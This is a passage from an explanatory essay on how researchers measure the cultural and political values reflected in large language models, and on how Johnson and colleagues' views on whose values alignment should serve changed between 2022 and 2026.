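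The language of the question can also matter more than who built the model. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave 260 survey items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped by language more than by model. An English-only test like Johnson's may therefore partly measure how a model answers English speakers.

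All of these comparisons treat a country as a single point. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey from 29 European countries and Israel. Each model answered each of 47 questions 20 times in English, and the researchers took its most common answer to each question. They scored how closely these answers matched each respondent's on a scale from 0 to 1.

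The models fitted richer and more educated people better, and people in western Europe better than those further east. The fit also varied with religion and occupation. A person's country explained about as much of the variation as all 15 social characteristics together, and combining the two explained considerably more. The question of whose values the models reflect therefore concerns class and education as well as nationality. The results support a western European lean, but they can't be used to test for an American one because the survey has no American respondents.

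The models in this study were further apart than those in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's. On the questions that every model answered, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average score of 0.745, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 0.608 and GPT-5.5 0.581. The two American models' scores differed more from each other than GPT-5.5's did from DeepSeek's. A higher score does not necessarily mean that a model is more representative, because a model can score well by always answering near the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

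### Objections to surveying models

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows how much the result can depend on the researcher's settings. He gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and compared their average answers with those of people in six countries. On his measure, the gap between Americans and Britons is 0.009 and the gap between Germans and Iranians is 0.069. The gap between Mistral and Americans was 0.022 when the model reasoned before answering and he drew many random samples. Changing only the sampling, so that Mistral always chose the most probable next token, raised the gap to 0.188, an increase more than twice the size of the gap between Germans and Iranians.

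The choice of measure also matters. KL divergence and the squared difference between averages had a correlation of 0.83 for Mistral but only 0.28 for Llama 3. Libovický recommends using more than one measure and at least 100 samples per question. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn drew 12 samples and Wightman and colleagues drew 20. Such small samples may be less of a problem for the larger models they tested. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's data, about 87% of repeated answers were the same, and Wightman and colleagues report that their results held up when they accounted for the variation.

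A model can also match a population on every question and still not resemble the people in it. People's answers are loosely linked. For example, someone who wants religion to have a bigger role in society may also be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický measured how much these links differed between populations, and between models and people. Human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95, while the models differed from people by 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral's answers were linked much too rigidly in the same setup that best matched the American averages. Johnson's benchmark would miss this because it scores each question separately.

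Models have probably also memorised the questions and results of the World Values Survey, which has been public for decades. This is partly why Wightman and colleagues chose the European survey. A model that has memorised published American figures may reproduce them when asked a survey question, even if it doesn't favour American views in other writing.

Some survey questions change meaning in translation. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn noticed that the English survey asks about "having casual sex", while the Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal relationship. The German version asks about frequently changing partners. A difference between countries, or between a model's answers in two languages, may therefore come partly from the translation. Other questions make little sense for software. When asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes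 "not at all important", explaining that an AI does not need leisure. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore compared values using only answers to prompts that asked for a human or national point of view.

Answering a survey is a different task from summarising a speech, and this is the objection that matters most for Johnson's original claim. Libovický points out that a model may endorse a value when asked about it directly and still write texts that express another. A chatbot could give a Dutch answer about guns and then add an American warning to its summary of an Australian law, or do the reverse. Johnson's own work doesn't show whether a model's survey answers match its summaries, because she tested summaries on GPT-3 and survey answers on PaLM, and does not report both for any one model.

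## Johnson's answer to whose values alignment should serve, 2022 to 2026

Summaries and surveys cannot settle which values a model ought to follow. Johnson's answer to that question has changed. In 2022 she and her co-authors wanted models to respect basic rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2026 they warned against treating any single moral framework, including human-rights discourse, as universal.

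### Basic rights and Nagel's types of conflict

In the 2022 preprint, Johnson and colleagues write that a language model should respect the objective interests of the people it deals with or affects, and that a definition of basic rights should limit what it may do. Within those limits, it should be able to handle conflicts between the value systems in its training data. They describe this as balancing Hume's "is", the many values people actually hold, with the "ought" of ethics charters. They think this balancing needs continuing human guidance, because values change and a model tuned only once could keep the values of that time.

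The basic rights give developers a fixed standard, which pluralism alone does not. Johnson and colleagues reject relativism partly because it would leave developers without such standards and could encourage hate speech and climate denial. But basic rights conflict with one another. The Universal Declaration guarantees both free expression and equal protection against discrimination, and people who accept both still disagree about hate speech.

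The preprint borrows two distinctions from Nagel to sort conflicts between values. A contingent conflict arises only in certain circumstances. For example, if two patients need a hospital's only ventilator, the doctor's duties to them conflict, but a second ventilator would end the conflict. A noncontingent conflict comes from the values themselves, and no higher value can settle it.

Noncontingent conflicts can be weak or strong. In a weak conflict, the values are incompatible but people who live by them can tolerate each other in the same country, as a monk and a father of six can. In a strong conflict, each side condemns the other, as when one group considers same-sex marriage a right and another considers it a sin.

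Nagel also lists five types of value, and Johnson and colleagues add a sixth. All six can support the same policy, as these invented reasons for admitting refugees show:

| Type of value | Meaning | A reason to admit refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Duties to particular people | They worked as interpreters for our army |
| Rights | Claims that everyone has | Anyone may seek asylum |
| Utility | Effects on people's welfare | It prevents more suffering than it causes |
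| Perfectionist ends | The worth of achievements such as art and science | Exiled scholars could continue their work |
| Private commitments | A person's own projects | I have devoted my life to this cause |
| Shared global responsibility (added in 2022) | A fair division of responsibility for global problems | Each rich country should take its share |

The preprint suggests that developers and users could label the values in a text and in the model's output, and compare the labels. One of the Merkel outputs in the 2026 article by Johnson and colleagues shows why this could help. It still favoured helping refugees, but warned that people treated badly "could become dangerous to us". Checking only whether the output supported helping refugees would find little change, while labelling its values with Nagel's list would show that part of the argument had moved from rights to utility.

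The labels help identify a conflict but not decide which side should win. The sixth type is also less neutral than the others, because the preprint defines it by particular goals, including environmental protection and sustainability. Johnson and colleagues point out that Confucian and Daoist ethics emphasise harmony and virtue, but harmony has no obvious place on the list.

### The developers' approach in 2021 and 2022

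OpenAI had already tried a more direct method in 2021, when its researchers Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small set of texts written to express values chosen with guidance from American and international human-rights law. People then rated the model's answers on sensitive subjects. According to Johnson and colleagues, Solaiman and Dennison reported that a small dataset could change the model's behaviour significantly. They also acknowledged that they worked from a US-centric perspective and that there is no universal standard for harmful content. Google researchers took the values for LaMDA from human-rights charters.

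A good argument for choosing values in this way is that a model has to give some answer, and a developer who declines to choose its values leaves the choice to the training data. Outsiders can also read a written standard and object to it, which they cannot do with values spread through billions of web pages.

In 2022 Johnson and colleagues largely accepted this approach. They called Google's work "commendable" and considered OpenAI's method beneficial, though they wanted more diverse raters and more attention to minority voices. By 2026 they were more critical and wrote that OpenAI's dataset had embedded "specific cultural frames" because it relied heavily on American raters. Their two descriptions of those raters do not match. In the preprint they say 74% were white and 77% were aged 25 to 44, but in the article they say 77% were white and 74% were US citizens.

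The 2026 article also mentions Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge answers by a written list of principles. It cites critics who say that choosing a "constitution" favours some moral frameworks over others. This is true of any method of choosing values, including the one Johnson and colleagues recommend.

### Public debate after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the public debate turned to whether AI could destroy humanity. Johnson took part in the University of Sydney's *Rise of the machines* (2023), a public discussion held in July with Sandra Peter of the university's business school and the legal scholar Jose-Miguel Bello Villarino. The organisers asked what people should do if human-level AI carried a 10% chance of an "extremely negative outcome".

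In her thesis, Johnson recalls that people at interviews, panels and conferences kept asking her why figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, nicknamed the "Godfather of AI", saw signs of early consciousness in language models when she did not. She concluded that the two sides had different ideas about what a test can show.

Johnson's example is a well-known test of common sense that asks what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". The answer is the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" changes it to the suitcase. Functionalists define an ability by what a system does, so they would take a high score on such puzzles as evidence of reasoning. Constructivists ask how the test's design and social setting shaped the result, and whether the puzzles measure reasoning at all. Johnson associates functionalism with researchers concerned about existential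 risk and constructivism with those concerned about present harms. She adds that a person can hold both views and that most researchers on both sides have good intentions.

This explains the disagreement about consciousness better than the one about danger. A system that can plan a cyberattack is dangerous whether or not it is conscious, and even if the tests of its reasoning are poor. But the debate helps explain the direction of Johnson's later work. A speaker profile from this period, Conffab's *Bec Johnson*, describes her subject as "human-centred AI value alignment", while her thesis is mainly about evaluation.

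### Human rights as a parochial ethic

In their 2026 article, Johnson and colleagues argue that AI used around the world "cannot coherently align with a single moral framework". They write that liberal individualism, utilitarianism and human-rights discourse all risk "exporting a parochial ethic as if it were universal". They note that critics have accused the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, their own example of basic rights in 2022, of privileging Western liberal values.

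"Coherently" is too strong, because a company could align a model with utilitarianism everywhere without contradicting itself. The article's objection is moral. It argues that doing so would reinforce existing inequalities of power and push other traditions aside.

The same article recommends including UN and UNESCO texts in training and evaluation, as "reference points or stress tests". Using a UN convention as a stress test is compatible with the article's warning, because the convention only has to express clear values. If a model's summary reverses those values, the summary is wrong whether or not the convention is right. Training a model on the convention may conflict with the warning, because it makes the model more likely to write in the convention's terms, which could spread the discourse the article warns about.

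Many countries negotiated these texts, so Johnson and colleagues could reply that the texts do not simply present one culture's values as universal. The UN General Assembly adopted the women's convention by 130 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, and all 193 UNESCO members adopted the AI recommendation. But governments cast those votes, and a government can sign a text that many of its citizens reject. By the article's count, six UN members, including Iran and the United States, have not ratified the convention. Countries also negotiated the Universal Declaration, so negotiation alone cannot explain why these texts are safe anchors and the Declaration is suspect.

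The article supports using UN texts as anchors by reporting that GPT-3 preserved their values, but the counts are too small to show much. Even if the effect is real, GPT-3 may have preserved the language of rights because its training data contained so much of it. In that case, the result would be a sign of the dominance that worries Johnson and a poor reason to add more of that language.

### The case for describing values first

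In her thesis, Johnson criticises tests with predetermined right answers. One of her examples is the ETHICS dataset, a test of moral judgement that draws partly on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was in the wrong. Johnson asks whose morals the forum represents.

Suppose a man refuses to lend his brother money for a wedding, and most readers say he did nothing wrong. A prescriptive test would mark a model correct for agreeing. A descriptive test would measure how often the model agrees, say, 80% of the time, and compare that with the views of people in several countries. If 75% of people in one country agreed and 30% in another, the comparison would show that the answers the prescriptive test marked correct were closer to the first country's views.

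MaSH Loops extend this approach from a model's answers to the people and institutions around it. The framework draws on enactivism, the theory that meaning comes from acting in the world and responding to it. "Human in the loop" usually means a person checks or corrects a system, and Iyad Rahwan's "society in the loop" means institutions negotiate how algorithms should behave. Johnson combines these two older ideas and adds the changes that feedback makes to the model.

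Johnson illustrates a feedback loop with a content policy on what counts as "safe". The policy changes the instructions for human raters, whose ratings change the model during fine-tuning. The new model then affects what users ask and how people talk in public, which feeds into the next cycle. If the policy required raters to mark down criticism of religion, for example, the model might become more deferential to religion. Someone who tested only the model's answers could mistake this deference for a value learned from web text. To find the source, a researcher would need to compare the model before and after the policy, and preferably also compare ratings from raters given different instructions.

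This is more useful for finding where values enter a system than for deciding whether the result is acceptable. Johnson's questions for evaluators include whether a system can "adapt appropriately" to its users and cultural context, and whether it can "recover ethically" from disruptions. Answering either question still requires a prescriptive standard of what is appropriate or ethical. Johnson also concedes that descriptive evaluations can become ambiguous and hard to standardise.

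Johnson also argues in her thesis that no evaluation is neutral, which creates another difficulty. She writes that "what we choose to measure determines what AI becomes in practice". If so, evaluators cannot simply reveal the values that a model already has. She proposes stating the assumptions behind a test, varying the wording and reporting the full range of answers, so that others can challenge the result. This is sensible, but her claim about measurement combines two effects. The wording of a question can change a model's answer, as her Google tests showed, but the choice of benchmark changes the model itself only if developers train it to score better.

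### Choosing between conflicting values

The GPT-3 study could largely avoid choosing between values because each summary had a source text. The researchers only needed to assume that a summary should keep the author's values, a prescriptive rule that people with very different moral views can accept. But when a user asks whether to report a brother's theft to the police, there is no source text for the answer to match. A survey could show how many people in each country would put family before the law, but not what the model should say. The model could follow the majority in the user's country, set out several views or ask what matters most to the user, but each option favours some values over others.

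Johnson and colleagues reply that they aim to show which values a model favours so that people can examine them critically, not "to adjudicate moral validity". That is a reasonable limit for an empirical study, but it leaves the choice of values to whoever acts on the results, often the developer in practice.

The philosophers they cite do not settle the matter either. According to the article, Joseph Raz would compare choices by basic preferences and James Griffin by overarching scales. Griffin's approach is hard to combine with the preprint's claim that some values have no common measure.

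Johnson's benchmark counts a minority view only in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up about 4% of Australia's population, so a proportionate survey sample of 1,813 Australians would include about 70 of them. A model that matched the survey perfectly would give their views about 4% of the weight. The article says that models should represent minority and marginalised groups, but if that means giving them more weight than their share of the population, the reason has to come from a principle such as fairness, not from the survey.

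Pluralism is a contested moral view too. A utilitarian thinks one value settles every conflict, and a religious believer may think God has already ranked the values. Anyone who designs an evaluation that treats these views as two among many is disagreeing with both. The preprint rejects absolutism and relativism mainly on the practical grounds that absolutism cannot accommodate diverse voices and relativism gives developers no standards. Those are reasons not to build a global product on either view, but they do not show that either is false.

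Descriptive evaluation is useful whether or not that argument succeeds. A utilitarian who wants a model to maximise happiness still needs to know whether its answers implicitly put liberty first, and a religious believer needs to know whether it misrepresents scripture. The case for measuring a model's values before trying to change them is therefore stronger than the article's further claim that pluralist evaluation is a "minimum condition" for deploying generative AI.
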